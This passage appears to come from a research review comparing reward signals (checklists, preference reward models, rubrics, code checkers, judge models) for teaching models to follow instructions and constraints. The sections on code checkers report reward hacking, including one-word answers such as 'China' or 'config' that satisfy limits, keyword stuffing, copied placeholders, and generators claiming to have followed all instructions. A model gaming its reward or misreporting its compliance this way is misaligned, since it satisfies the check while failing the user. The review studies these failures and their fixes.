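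They trained SD3.5-M on 100,000 prompts about spatial relations with several different rewards, and used GenEval to measure counting and position separately:

| Reward | Counting | Position |
|---|---|---|
| none (original generator) | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| PickScore | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| ImageReward | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| SpatialReward | 0.86 | 0.98 |

Training with PickScore raised counting accuracy by 18 points, even though PickScore could barely distinguish right numbers from wrong ones in tests by Su and colleagues. GenEval prompts specify at most four objects, and pictures with the wrong number may often have merged or duplicated objects that also look bad. If so, a preference for clean pictures would improve counting accuracy even if the reward model didn't count the objects. UnifiedReward, a vision-language model trained on broader human feedback on pictures, beat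 the detector-based reward on counting. So preference feedback can improve small counts, at least when the training prompts are full of objects and relations.

The results for position are less consistent. Training with PickScore hardly changed position scores, while training with ImageReward raised them by 42 points, even though ImageReward scored at chance on positions in the tests by Su and colleagues. ImageReward may judge positions better in generated pictures of two simple objects than in those tests. SpatialReward had the clearest lead on position, but GenEval, like SpatialReward, relies on an object detector, so part of that lead may come from training on something close to the test.

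*Getting Space Right* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that generators trained with fixed rules from tests such as GenEval kept improving on familiar prompts but eventually did worse on unfamiliar ones than before this training. One reason is that such rules often fail when one object partly hides another. The paper instead proposes a reward model that breaks the prompt into separate claims and uses tools such as an object detector or a depth estimator to check those it has low confidence in. This model picked the correct picture in 95.1% of pairs on the paper's own test. Training SD3.5-M with this reward, and moving from simple prompts to complex ones, raised its average score from 78.4 to 83.9.

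## Training language models on checklists instead of preference scores

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for text in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of its own answers to real users' requests. In one run, they used checklists to choose the better answer in each pair, and in the others they used a reward model or a judge without a checklist.

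### From a request to a training pair

A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote checklists for 130,000 requests. For each request, it received answers of varying quality from smaller models, then listed the ways an answer could fail as yes/no questions with importance weights from 0 to 100. The researchers also tried writing checklists from the request alone. On 50 requests, they preferred the checklists based on sample answers 56% of the time and the others 38% of the time. Items in the preferred kind more often tested a single thing.

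Every checklist also included a general requirement that the answer address the request directly and suit its context. Without this requirement, the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself.

The checklists then turned answers into training data:

1. The model in training wrote two answers to each request.
2. The 72B model scored each answer on each item from 0 to 100. It did this 25 times, and the researchers took the average.
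3. If a short program could test an item exactly, they averaged its verdict (0 or 100) with the judge's score.
4. The weighted average over all items gave the answer's total.
5. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, and trained the model on these with DPO.

With invented scores and equal weights, the two cold-brew answers might compare like this:

| Item | Plain answer, seven steps | Friendly answer, eight steps |
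|---|---|---|
| Exactly seven steps | program 100, judge 95: 97.5 | program 0, judge 70: 35 |
| Steps in order | 90 | 90 |
| No needless warning | 95 | 95 |
| Direct and suitable | 80 | 90 |
| Total | 90.6 | 77.5 |

The judge alone would have scored the answers 90.0 and 86.3, so the program widens the gap. But the program's result makes up only half of the item's score, so a lenient judge can still reduce the penalty for violating an exact constraint.

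Each training pair still records only which answer is better, so the experiment tests a more careful way of choosing the better answer. In the check-rate model, this is like raising the check rate to nearly 100% for every constraint on the checklist.

### Results on five tests

The reward models were Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and the smaller ArmoRM, both highly rated at the time. One of the judges without a checklist gave each answer a single overall score, and the other averaged scores for instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty.

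| What chose the better answer | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (original model) | 72.5 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 73.8 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| judge, overall score | 68.9 | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| judge, four qualities | 69.1 | 71.5 | 80.0 | – | 52.8 | 33.7 |
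| checklist | 72.6 | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first four columns measure how well answers obey constraints. On IFEval and FollowBench, an answer passes only if it meets every constraint, while InFoBench measures the share of constraints met. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval give win rates against GPT-4 on general requests. The table omits one FollowBench average because the published figures behind it are inconsistent.

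Only checklist training improved on the original model in every column. But its gain on strict IFEval, where programs check every constraint, was 0.1 points, well within the standard error of about two points for 541 prompts. So on this test, checklist training differed from the other methods mainly in avoiding the losses they caused.

Skywork's IFEval results suggest how such a loss can happen. Its strict score fell by 4.5 points while its loose score rose slightly. Loose scoring allows extras such as an introductory line or bold text, so the trained model may have learned to add friendly openings and formatting that made otherwise correct answers fail strict scoring.

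The reward models also came close to the checklist or beat it on some benchmarks. ArmoRM raised the InFoBench score by 5.4 points, nearly as much as the checklist's 6.0. Skywork did slightly better than the checklist on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval. Part of its AlpacaEval lead came from longer answers, but it was still ahead, 41.5 to 37.1, when scores were adjusted for length. Training on preference rewards therefore improved the model's answers to general requests and helped it meet many of the requirements in InFoBench, but did not reliably help it satisfy every constraint at once.

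FollowBench adds constraints to an instruction one at a time, from one to five. Training on Skywork's preference scores lowered the success rate from 87.4% to 79.6% with one constraint and raised it from 54.4% to 56.5% with five. Training on checklists made its largest gain with five constraints, reaching 61.8%. With that many constraints, a judgement of the whole answer would be most likely to miss one.

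### The checklist or the larger judge

The checklist judge was a 72B model, while the reward models were 27B and 8B, but the judge's size alone can't explain the improvement. When the same 72B model gave an overall score without a checklist, using a nearly identical prompt and also averaging 25 scores, the trained model did worse than the original on every test in the table. Training the small model to copy the 72B model's answers also lowered its results on all three constraint tests.

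The programs explain some of the gain. On FollowBench, the full method beat the judge without a checklist by 5.0 points, while a version with checklists but no programs beat it by 3.5. The quality of the checklists mattered too. Training on checklists written from the request alone gave a FollowBench score of 72.8 instead of 75.3, and left the strict IFEval score three points below the original model's.

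Even a capable judge can fail when it gives a single overall score. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, it gave 100 both to a correct translation and to a jumble of several languages. With a checklist, the same judge gave them 95.2 and 0. Skywork distinguished these two responses, but it also gave 33.1 and 8.0 to two acceptable sentences containing the word "dense". Gaps like that between acceptable responses add preferences to the training data that have nothing to do with the request.

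The comparison doesn't show that checklists beat every reward model trained on preferences. This version of Skywork scored only 40.3% on the precise-instruction test by Malik and colleagues. The newer 8B Skywork model did much better on that test and might have chosen better training pairs.

Accuracy at predicting preferences is a poor guide to choosing between checklists and preference scores for training. The checklist method was the better training signal for constraints, even though Skywork scored higher on the original RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two answers. Skywork scored 89.9% on difficult chat questions and 93.0% on safety, while the checklist method scored 80.7% and 71.4%.

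### Which constraints improved

Viswanathan and colleagues also divide the FollowBench results by type of constraint:

| Training | Format | Style | Situation | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60.0 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 60.0 |
| Skywork | 62.7 | 88.0 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| ArmoRM | 62.0 | 89.3 | 71.8 | 58.4 |
| checklist, judge only | 68.7 | 91.3 | 80.0 | 55.2 |
| checklist, programs only | 62.7 | 90.7 | 81.8 | 59.2 |
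| checklist, judge and programs | 64.0 | 90.7 | 80.0 | 66.4 |

Format is the category closest to structural constraints. The reward models improved format scores slightly, and the full checklist method scored only one or two points higher than they did. Its large advantage was on content requests, such as considering inflation when discussing interest rates. Surprisingly, the checklist method did best on format without the programs. The differences in format scores could be chance, because the scores are consistent with a sample of about 150 prompts, which would give each a standard error of about four points.

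FollowBench has no separate category for counting, ordering or conditionals. The experiment is good evidence that checklists help a model attend to the whole request, but much weaker evidence that they teach it to count.

Scoring all the pairs also took a lot of compute, about four days on eight H100 processors. Using 5 scores per item instead of 25 cut the time by more than half and preserved much of the benefit, though gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

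### Learning from answers written with and without a constraint

A small model that judges one constraint at a time would take much less compute. In *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025), Ren, He and colleagues train such a model without human labels, and largely the same team tests it further in *Instructions are all you need* (2025).

They start with a simple request and add up to five constraints, which GPT-4o wrote, one by one. A language model answers each version. The answer written just after a constraint was added serves as an example of obeying it, and the answer written just before serves as an example of breaking it. For the cold-brew prompt, the data might look like this:

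| Constraint | Labelled "broken" | Labelled "met" |
|---|---|---|
| exactly seven steps | answer to the plain request | answer to the request with the first constraint |
| a warning only if a step uses heat | answer to the request with the first constraint | answer to the request with both constraints |

The model learns to predict the label from the answer and the constraint. Each constraint appears once with each label, so its wording alone doesn't predict the label. The middle answer also appears with both labels, so, as with shared-image pairs, the model can't rely on how appealing the answer is.

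Some labels will be wrong, because an answer can have seven steps by luck or miss the number despite the instruction. Suppose answers meet a constraint with probability a when the prompt includes it and b when it doesn't. A model with unlimited data that attends only to compliance would then predict "met" with probability

a / (a + b) for answers that meet the constraint, and (1 − a) / (2 − a − b) for answers that break it.

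With a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, these are 86% and 31%, so the model can separate the two kinds of answer despite the noise. Conditionals can be harder. Few people or models would put a heat warning in a cold-brew recipe anyway, so b might be 0.9. Then 90% of the "broken" labels would be wrong, leaving few real violations to learn from. A better training request would have a condition that often changes what the answer should contain.

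The labels in the team's own data seem fairly accurate. Three people ranked the answers in 50 groups, and their rankings almost matched the order in which the constraints were added (a Kendall's tau of 0.94). Training the reward model on human labels instead did not make it significantly more accurate.

During reinforcement learning, programs check the exact constraints and the small model checks the rest. The reward is the average over all constraints. One example assigns a 25-word limit to the small model, although a program could easily count the words.

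The later study used several reward methods to train the same generator, a 7B reasoning model. The times are for judging a group of answers to a request with five constraints. The last three columns give the share of prompts on which the trained generator met every constraint.

| Reward | Agreement with people (tau) | Time | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original generator) | – | – | 61.7 | 36.0 | 41.7 |
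| QwQ-32B, one constraint at a time | 0.748 | 37.1 s | 72.5 | 46.0 | 51.1 |
| QwQ-32B, whole instruction | 0.732 | 35.7 s | 69.9 | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| 7B model trained with Bradley–Terry loss | 0.488 | 0.4 s | 65.6 | 40.0 | 39.4 |
| 7B model, one constraint at a time | 0.612 | 0.3 s | 71.7 | 42.0 | 49.1 |

The small per-constraint model was over 100 times faster than the large judge, QwQ-32B. Its judgments matched people's clearly less well, but training with it still produced most of the large judge's gain on IFEval and FollowBench and a little over half of it on CFBench. A reward can therefore be useful without matching the best judge.

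The two rows for QwQ-32B also separate the effect of itemised judgement from the strength of the judge, because both use the same model. Training with QwQ-32B as the reward gave scores 5.3 points higher on FollowBench and 2.6 points higher on IFEval when it considered constraints separately, even though its rankings were only slightly closer to people's.

The 7B Bradley–Terry reward model improved scores on IFEval and CFBench but lowered FollowBench by about two points, while the 7B per-constraint reward model improved all three. Both models probably learned from the same answers. If so, the label format made a difference even without careless raters. Per-constraint labels identify which constraint separated two answers, information that a single preference leaves out.

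The learned model does not replace programs, however. When Ren and colleagues also used it for the exact constraints, scores fell from 71.7 to 67.5 on IFEval and from 27.0 to 20.1 on Collie, a test of unfamiliar text constraints.

Neither study reports separate results for ordering or conditionals. The closest result is on ComplexBench, the older test with branching instructions. The generator's overall score there rose from 55.2 to 60.7, but that score also covers many instructions without branches.

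### Rubrics written by people

Automatically written checklists can omit requirements or misread them. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had experts write both the requests and the rubrics for a test of 1,645 conversations, and kept only requests on which a language model had failed. One rubric checks whether a list of hikes has five to eight entries, ordered from shortest to longest by duration. The test also includes conditional instructions.

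Training required many more rubrics than experts could write, so the researchers fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick on several thousand expert rubrics to write more. Fine-tuning raised the model's F1 score against held-out expert rubrics from 0.639 to 0.790.

They also trained a copy of the model as a verifier. Experts had judged answers on every item of a rubric and explained their verdicts. The researchers first trained the verifier to imitate these judgements, then rewarded it for each verdict that agreed with the expert's. Its F1 score rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as that of o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The human labels were separate verdicts on each requirement rather than overall votes.

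Reinforcement learning with this verifier improved Llama 4 Maverick on all three parts of the test:

| Share of answers that meet every item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Complex single requests | 60.7% | 66.4% |
| Instructions carried through a conversation | 51.0% | 56.4% |
| System prompts | 42.4% | 51.5% |

The IFEval score hardly changed, from 89.9 before training to 90.0 after. He et al. did not train the same model on a preference reward, so the gains show that rubrics work but not that they work better than preferences. They also don't give separate results for counting, ordering or conditionals.

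The generator received a reward of 1 if it met every item and 0 otherwise, so a wrong count alone reduced the reward to 0. The average score on the test was 58.1 with this all-or-nothing reward and 53.6 with a reward proportional to the share of items met. Partial credit did better on instructions carried through a conversation (64.4 against 56.4) but much worse on single requests (49.8 against 66.4). It isn't clear why the two parts differ so much.

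The team also had to add two items to every rubric, one against self-praise and one against unfinished answers. Earlier versions of the generator had learned to write that they had followed all instructions.

Exact counts remained a weakness. In one example, the model had to write a party invitation with only five exclamation points. He and colleagues present the invitation from the model trained with the fine-tuned verifier as the better result, but it has ten.

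### When a generated rubric misleads the judge

In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) give evidence against writing a new rubric for every request. They tested five general judge models, one a reasoning version of another, on RewardBench 2. Each model judged first without a rubric and then with one it had written from the request alone. With the rubric, the average score fell for four of the five. Qwen3-8B, for instance, dropped from 57.0% to 50.6%, largely because it did worse on safety and factual accuracy.

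Precise instructions were an exception, with scores rising for four judges and staying the same for the fifth. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 45.0% to 56.7% and Qwen3-8B from 30.0% to 34.7%. The test had only 60 such prompts, so the smaller gains may be due to chance, but the pattern makes sense. When a prompt asks for seven steps, the criterion is in the request, but whoever writes a rubric before seeing the answers can't predict which factual error will separate them.

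In a sample of failures, the most common problems were missing criteria (34%) and criteria that were misaligned or too rigid (24%). For precise instructions, many failures occurred because the judge got a check wrong even though the rubric included the right one, which a better checklist would not fix.

### Can labelled comparisons teach a rule about counting?

Yue and colleagues propose replacing the rubrics with a written guide for each type of task. DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes several candidate judging procedures based on 100 labelled cases, which include the judge's attempts and the correct choices. The researchers keep the procedures that work best on those same cases, and the model then adds more specific principles. The finished guide goes into the judge's prompt, and the judge needs no training.

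One of these guides includes a rule to penalise heavily any violation of an explicit constraint, including a count or a format. The rule also covers ordering. In the guide's example, the request is for 20 musical groups from the 2000s in random order, and an answer that lists them chronologically should lose.

The rule can't show what people's overall preferences contain, because the 100 cases come from the factual accuracy part of RewardBench 2, which wasn't labeled by ordinary human votes. Malik and colleagues labeled the answers by asking two language models whether each one was accurate and keeping only the verdicts on which they agreed. Some of the wrong answers came from models instructed to make subtle errors. If the guide had come from ordinary human votes, it would suggest that the votes contain a usable signal about counts, which a model can recover by putting it into words.

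A second guide, for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding questions, treats a count that is off by more than one as a critical error, but an extra character as a minor error if the answer remains clear. The questions come from JudgeBench, whose labels depend on correct answers rather than taste.

The rules may not have come from the labels. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had surely learned beforehand that a list of 20 should have 20 items, and it could have written the rule after seeing a single such request. The selection step tests whole guides, so it can keep a rule because other parts of the guide are useful.

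The guides do help with precise instructions. On that part of RewardBench 2, the guide raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 45.0% to 76.1% and Qwen3-8B's from 30.0% to 42.8%. In this case, programs supplied the labels, so the guide was based on exact checks. Some of the gain may also come from just telling the judge to check constraints first.

A fairer test of preference data would use human votes cast without a checklist. It would compare guides written from the real votes with guides written from the same cases after shuffling the votes. If the rule about counts appeared equally often in both sets of guides, it would have come from the model's prior knowledge. If it appeared mainly in guides written from the real votes, those votes would contain some information about counts. The researchers could then measure how much that information helps by removing the rule from the guide and testing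 the judge on answers that differ only in the number of items.

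## How code checkers and judge models fail as rewards

When a program can test a constraint, developers can use the test result as the reward instead of human preferences. The program checks every response for that constraint, but the reward covers nothing else. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained language models this way in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* and tested whether the models also got better at following constraints they had not been trained on.

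IFEval, the usual test of exact instructions, draws on only 25 constraint templates, and some models with as few as 2 billion parameters score above 80% on it. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that models had learned those templates rather than a general skill. They wrote 58 new constraints, such as including exactly N numbers or keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Their test, IFBench, adds one or two of these to each of 300 real user requests. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50% on it.

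Two benchmarks are called IFBench. Below, the name means the test by Pyatkin and colleagues unless stated otherwise. The IFBench in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers, so scores on the two benchmarks can't be compared.

### What code-checked rewards teach

For training, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote another 29 constraints, called IFTrain, and combined them with those from IFEval. They then trained a model with GRPO, rewarding it for each constraint it met according to a checking program. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 that had already been through preference training.

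| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench, all constraints | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| IFBench, counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| IFBench, format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| IFBench, words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| IFBench, sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 33.5 | 21.3 |

None of the IFBench constraints appeared in training, so the model's improvement on them shows that it learned something more general than the rules it was trained on. Scores on counting constraints improved least, though they also started highest.

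The skill did not transfer fully even from one range of numbers to another. In one experiment, training prompts set limits of 20 to 40 sentences and test prompts set limits of 1 to 20, with similar splits for other constraints. Models trained this way consistently scored lower than models whose training covered the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test range worked at least as well as training on the test range alone.

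The researchers also turned the programs' verdicts into preference pairs, each with one answer that met every constraint and one that broke at least one. Training on these pairs with DPO gave an IFEval score of 79.7, against 89.7 for GRPO on the same prompts. On IFBench the scores were 29.3 and 30.6, a difference within the noise. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label format, because GRPO learns from answers the model generates during training, while the pairs came from five other models.

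### Correct form without an answer

The 12-point fall on AlpacaEval shows that this reward made the model's answers worse. One training request asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required at least 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted passages. The trained model filled its answer with the keywords, repeated over and over in bold.

To follow the same problem through training, Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain and examined 200 answers to separate prompts every ten steps. The median answer fell from 114 words at the start to 28.5 at step 180, by which point the reward had reached its maximum, and to 18 at step 390. By step 390, 38% of answers had fewer than 30 words and scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

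One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911–12 revolution, with no word used more than four times. The model answered "China" and got full marks. A model can most easily meet any upper limit on words or repetition by writing almost nothing, and a minimum encourages padding.

The same thing happened in other models. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained two of these both with and without reasoning, which made five settings in total. Averaged over the five, the share of IFBench constraints met rose from 27.0% to 44.9%. The judge model GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well the answers dealt with the underlying request, and this rating fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

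Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because a recipe that never repeats a word will read strangely. But quality also fell by 1.3 points on prompts where the model met the constraints both before and after training. One such prompt asked for an explanation of some Python code without using any word more than five times. The original model's explanation obeyed the limit and scored 7. After training, the model wrote only "config", which also obeyed the limit but scored 1.

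Yoon and colleagues found similar answers from leading models. Asked to include exactly five numbers in an explanation, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4". Its answer to the same request without the constraint was rated 9.3. This doesn't prove that code-checked training caused the failure, but the released OLMo 3 models can be compared before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later version obeyed more constraints but answered less well, though the reinforcement learning also included other tasks.

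In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) built trap prompts to measure such behaviour. For example, when a prompt asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, a model can copy the placeholder "title" instead of writing a title. Other traps detect dummy list entries, meaningless repetition and copied section markers. When only programs provided the reward, the model triggered up to 66% of the traps. The usual KL penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent this. Yoon and colleagues found that a KL penalty strong enough to preserve quality in their smallest model let compliance rise only from 22.2% to 23.0%.

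### Adding the request back to the reward

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to protect quality with a reward model trained on preferences. If V is the reward from the programs and S is the preference score, the combined reward is

- V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7
- V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
- V if V ≤ 0.

The threshold of 7 is about the average preference score. With this reward, the AlpacaEval score fell to 31.6 instead of 21.3, but the IFBench score reached only 30.0 instead of 44.6, so about three-quarters of the gain on unfamiliar constraints disappeared. The runs also differed in other settings, such as the number of answers per prompt.

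The formula may explain part of the loss. Suppose a prompt has three constraints worth one point each. An appealing answer that breaks one constraint gets 2 + 1 = 3, while a less appealing answer that meets all three gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The bonus requires meeting only one constraint, so a high preference score can outweigh a broken constraint.

Guo and colleagues made the quality check a condition for reward instead. A judge model decides whether the answer does what the user wanted, and the answer is rewarded only if it passes this check and all the others. This resembles a stronger form of the vetoes used in image training. The researchers report that it cut the rate of hacking from 14.5% to 7.6%. Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score still rose from 72.6 to 83.7. Without the check, the model reached 90.0 on IFEval but hacked far more often, so the higher score was misleading.

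CALIF, a method by Yoon and colleagues, needs no second model. It uses the starting model to calculate how likely an answer would be if the prompt contained only the request. "Config", for example, has a low likelihood as a reply to a request for an explanation. Rewarding high likelihood alone failed because repetitive text is also easy to predict. Answers from the smallest model grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality fell from 4.0 to 1.9.

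CALIF therefore gives a bonus only to answers whose likelihood falls within a range. The starting model answers the request once with the constraints and once without them, and the likelihoods of these two answers set the lower and upper limits. An answer within the range gets the bonus if it meets at least one constraint. An answer below the lower limit keeps its ordinary reward, and one above the upper limit gets no reward.

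| Reward | Constraints met on IFBench | Quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| none (original models) | 27.0% | 4.5 |
| programs only | 44.9% | 3.0 |
| programs with CALIF | 34.6% | 4.6 |

Protecting quality again removed more than half of the compliance gain, although some of the lost gain came from useless answers like "config". Yoon and colleagues also tried a bonus from a 30-billion-parameter judge on two of the models, which gave slightly higher quality and slightly lower compliance than CALIF. The judge used the same rating instructions as the final evaluation, which probably favoured the judge bonus on quality.

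### Constraints on part of an answer

Goldstein and colleagues put the content of the request into the constraints. Most requests in their training set, LIFT-Train, are for a document with a given outline, with each constraint attached to one section. In a document about the ice hockey world championships, the history section might have to be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and explain how the event began. These constraints are scoped, so each test applies only to its own section, as with Mao and Chen's checkers.

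Programs check the language and the keyword, and a judge model checks whether the section covers the event's origins. Following the outline makes up 10% of the reward, and the other constraints make up 90%. A one-word answer would therefore receive almost no reward.

When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on LIFT-Train, the median answer length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no answer under 30 words scored 0.8 or more. Only training on IFTrain made the answers collapse in length, though lengths on the two datasets aren't comparable because LIFT-Train asks for documents and IFTrain asks for all kinds of answers.

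Goldstein and colleagues credit the content requirements with keeping the answers long, and scoping was probably not the cause. A version of LIFT-Train that applied its constraints to the whole answer, but still rewarded the model for covering the requested content, also trained without a collapse.

Preventing the collapse did not teach the model to obey unfamiliar exact constraints:

| Test | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
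|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| AdvancedIF (expert rubrics) | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

LIFT-Train's programs cover only a few kinds of constraint, such as language, capital letters, emoji and keywords, which may be why so little carried over to IFBench. On the two tests that also judge content, training on LIFT-Train gave slightly better results than training on IFTrain.

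Narrowing what the judge has to check helps it catch violations. Goldstein and colleagues compared verdicts from their judge, Gemma-4-31B, with human verdicts on 305 cases, 78 of which were violations. The judge caught 10 violations when it saw the whole document and the full prompt, and 33 when it saw only the relevant passage and one constraint. False alarms rose only from 3 to 6. Even then, the judge missed more than half of the violations.

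### Judges that approve too much

A judge model that overlooks violations rewards answers that contain them. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Precision over Diversity*, tested how much this matters by splitting 22,000 training prompts by type of constraint. Programs could check the constraints in 22.3% of the prompts. The judge model, Qwen3-32B, checked the constraints in the rest, such as keeping a polite tone. An answer got a reward of 1 if it met every constraint and 0 otherwise. The table gives average scores on five tests of instruction following.

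| Generator | Before | Program-checked prompts | Judge-scored prompts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.6 | 57.9 | 55.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.0 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.6 | 62.4 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.7 | 46.5 | 44.1 | 46.7 |

Training on program-checked constraints alone beat training on the mixture for two of the four generators and trailed it for the other two, never by more than 0.6 points. These results don't support the abstract's claim that program-checked constraints alone were consistently better. They did beat judge-scored constraints alone every time, and adding more than three times as many prompts with judge-scored constraints brought almost no benefit.

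Three of the five tests also contain only constraints that programs can check. On CFBench, which covers softer requirements too, the mixture was ahead by two or three points for two generators and level for the others. So the judge-scored prompts may have taught something that most of the tests don't measure.

Zeng and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with those of three human experts on 200 prompts to find out why the judge was a weaker reward. The table shows the share of violations that each checker caught.

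| Checker | Type of constraint | All constraints at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| program | exact | – | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | exact | 30.6% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | other | 20.9% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | exact | 65.7% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | other | 63.8% | 74.5% |

The share of violations a judge catches has much the same effect as the check rate. Suppose half of a large group of answers meet the constraints, and the judge approves all of those but catches only some of the violations. With a perfect checker, GRPO gives the compliant answers an advantage 2 points higher than the rest. The average gap falls to about 1.2 if the judge catches 54.7% of violations, and to about 0.7 if it catches 20.9%.

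If the judge's misses were random, training would still push in the right direction, only more weakly. To test this, Zeng and colleagues gave full reward to randomly chosen answers during program-checked training. This did no harm at rates up to 10%, but higher rates lowered performance. A real judge's mistakes can be more harmful than random ones because a generator can learn which violations the judge tends to miss. Training on the judge-scored prompts alone produced rewards about 4% higher than training on the program-checked ones but test results about 2% lower, which is some sign that this happened.

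To fix the problem, the researchers allowed at most one judge-scored constraint per prompt and dropped prompts that the generator never satisfied in a trial run. Together, these changes raised Qwen2.5-7B's average to 64.8, from 57.3 with the original mixture. But dropping the unsatisfied prompts alone raised it to 62.7, so most of the improvement didn't come from making the judge's task easier.

Judge models may still lower the reward for empty answers. Guo and colleagues found slightly more reward hacking when they removed the judge-scored criteria and kept only those checked by programs. Zeng and colleagues might have missed this effect because a model can score well on three of their five tests without answering the request.

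### Unstable verdicts on single constraints

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests judges' verdicts on each of 653 constraints from 141 instructions. People had labelled each constraint as met, partly met or broken. The researchers ran each judge once to measure accuracy and five more times, with some randomness, to see whether its verdicts changed. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so rare violations count as much as common successes. The last row gives scores, calculated from the labels, for a judge that always answers "met".

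| Judge | Correct verdicts | Macro-F1 | Verdicts that changed over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 85.8% | 0.598 | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 82.8% | 0.637 | 5.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 84.8% | 0.603 | 14.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, without reasoning | 82.2% | 0.585 | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0% | 0.441 | 35.4% |
| always "met" | 85.0% | 0.306 | 0% |

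Only three of the seven models were more accurate than a judge that approves everything, and by less than a point. Their macro-F1 scores show that they recognised some failures, but judges tended to label partly met constraints as met. That makes them poorly suited to rewarding an exact count, since a response with seven of eight required steps should fail.

Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four models tested both with and without it, but made three of them less consistent. Rewording the judge's instructions, for instance by reordering the constraints, changed between 2.9% and 10.5% of verdicts.

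In GRPO, a single wrong rejection can have as large an effect as a rare success. If eight answers all have the required seven steps and the judge wrongly fails one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.6. The generator then learns to avoid whatever distinguishes it from the other seven. Taking a majority vote over several runs of the judge should reduce random errors, but it can't correct a judge that approves the same violation every time.

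### Dividing the work

Programs are the best choice for checking constraints that depend only on the text, such as the number of list items, a word limit, alphabetical order or a forbidden letter. But a program's definition of a constraint can be too crude. One IFBench constraint requires a certain number of different coordinating conjunctions, and a program that only matches the word "for" would count it even when it is a preposition. Mismatches like this may be one reason experts found violations that Zeng and colleagues' programs had missed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews research on such errors.

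A conditional instruction has to be interpreted before a program can check it. *LsrIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) divides this work between a judge model and a program. Suppose the instruction is to reply to a customer in at most 50 words if the message is a complaint, and otherwise to list three products. GPT-4.1 classifies the message as a complaint or not. If it is a complaint, the program checks only the word limit. Averaging the scores for both branches would also reward the reply for listing products, which the instruction doesn't call for in response to a complaint.

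Without this selection of the active branch, a 7B model scored 67.9 instead of 71.5 on IFEval after training, and 44 instead of 47 on CFBench. Neither score measures conditionals separately, so the experiment supports the method only indirectly.

In this design, the condition depends on the user's message, so the judge has to check it only once per prompt. The cold-brew warning is harder because its condition depends on the answer. One answer might start by wetting the grounds with hot water, while another uses only cold water, so the judge has to check whether each answer uses heat before a program can check for the warning.

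For a sequence of tasks, Ren and colleagues multiply each task's reward by a factor λ for every earlier task that failed. With λ = 0.5, an answer that fails the first of three tasks and completes the other two gets (0 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.33 instead of 0.67. This discourages the generator from skipping ahead, but it does not check whether the parts appear in the right order. A program can check the order if the parts have recognisable labels; otherwise, a judge has to identify the parts first.

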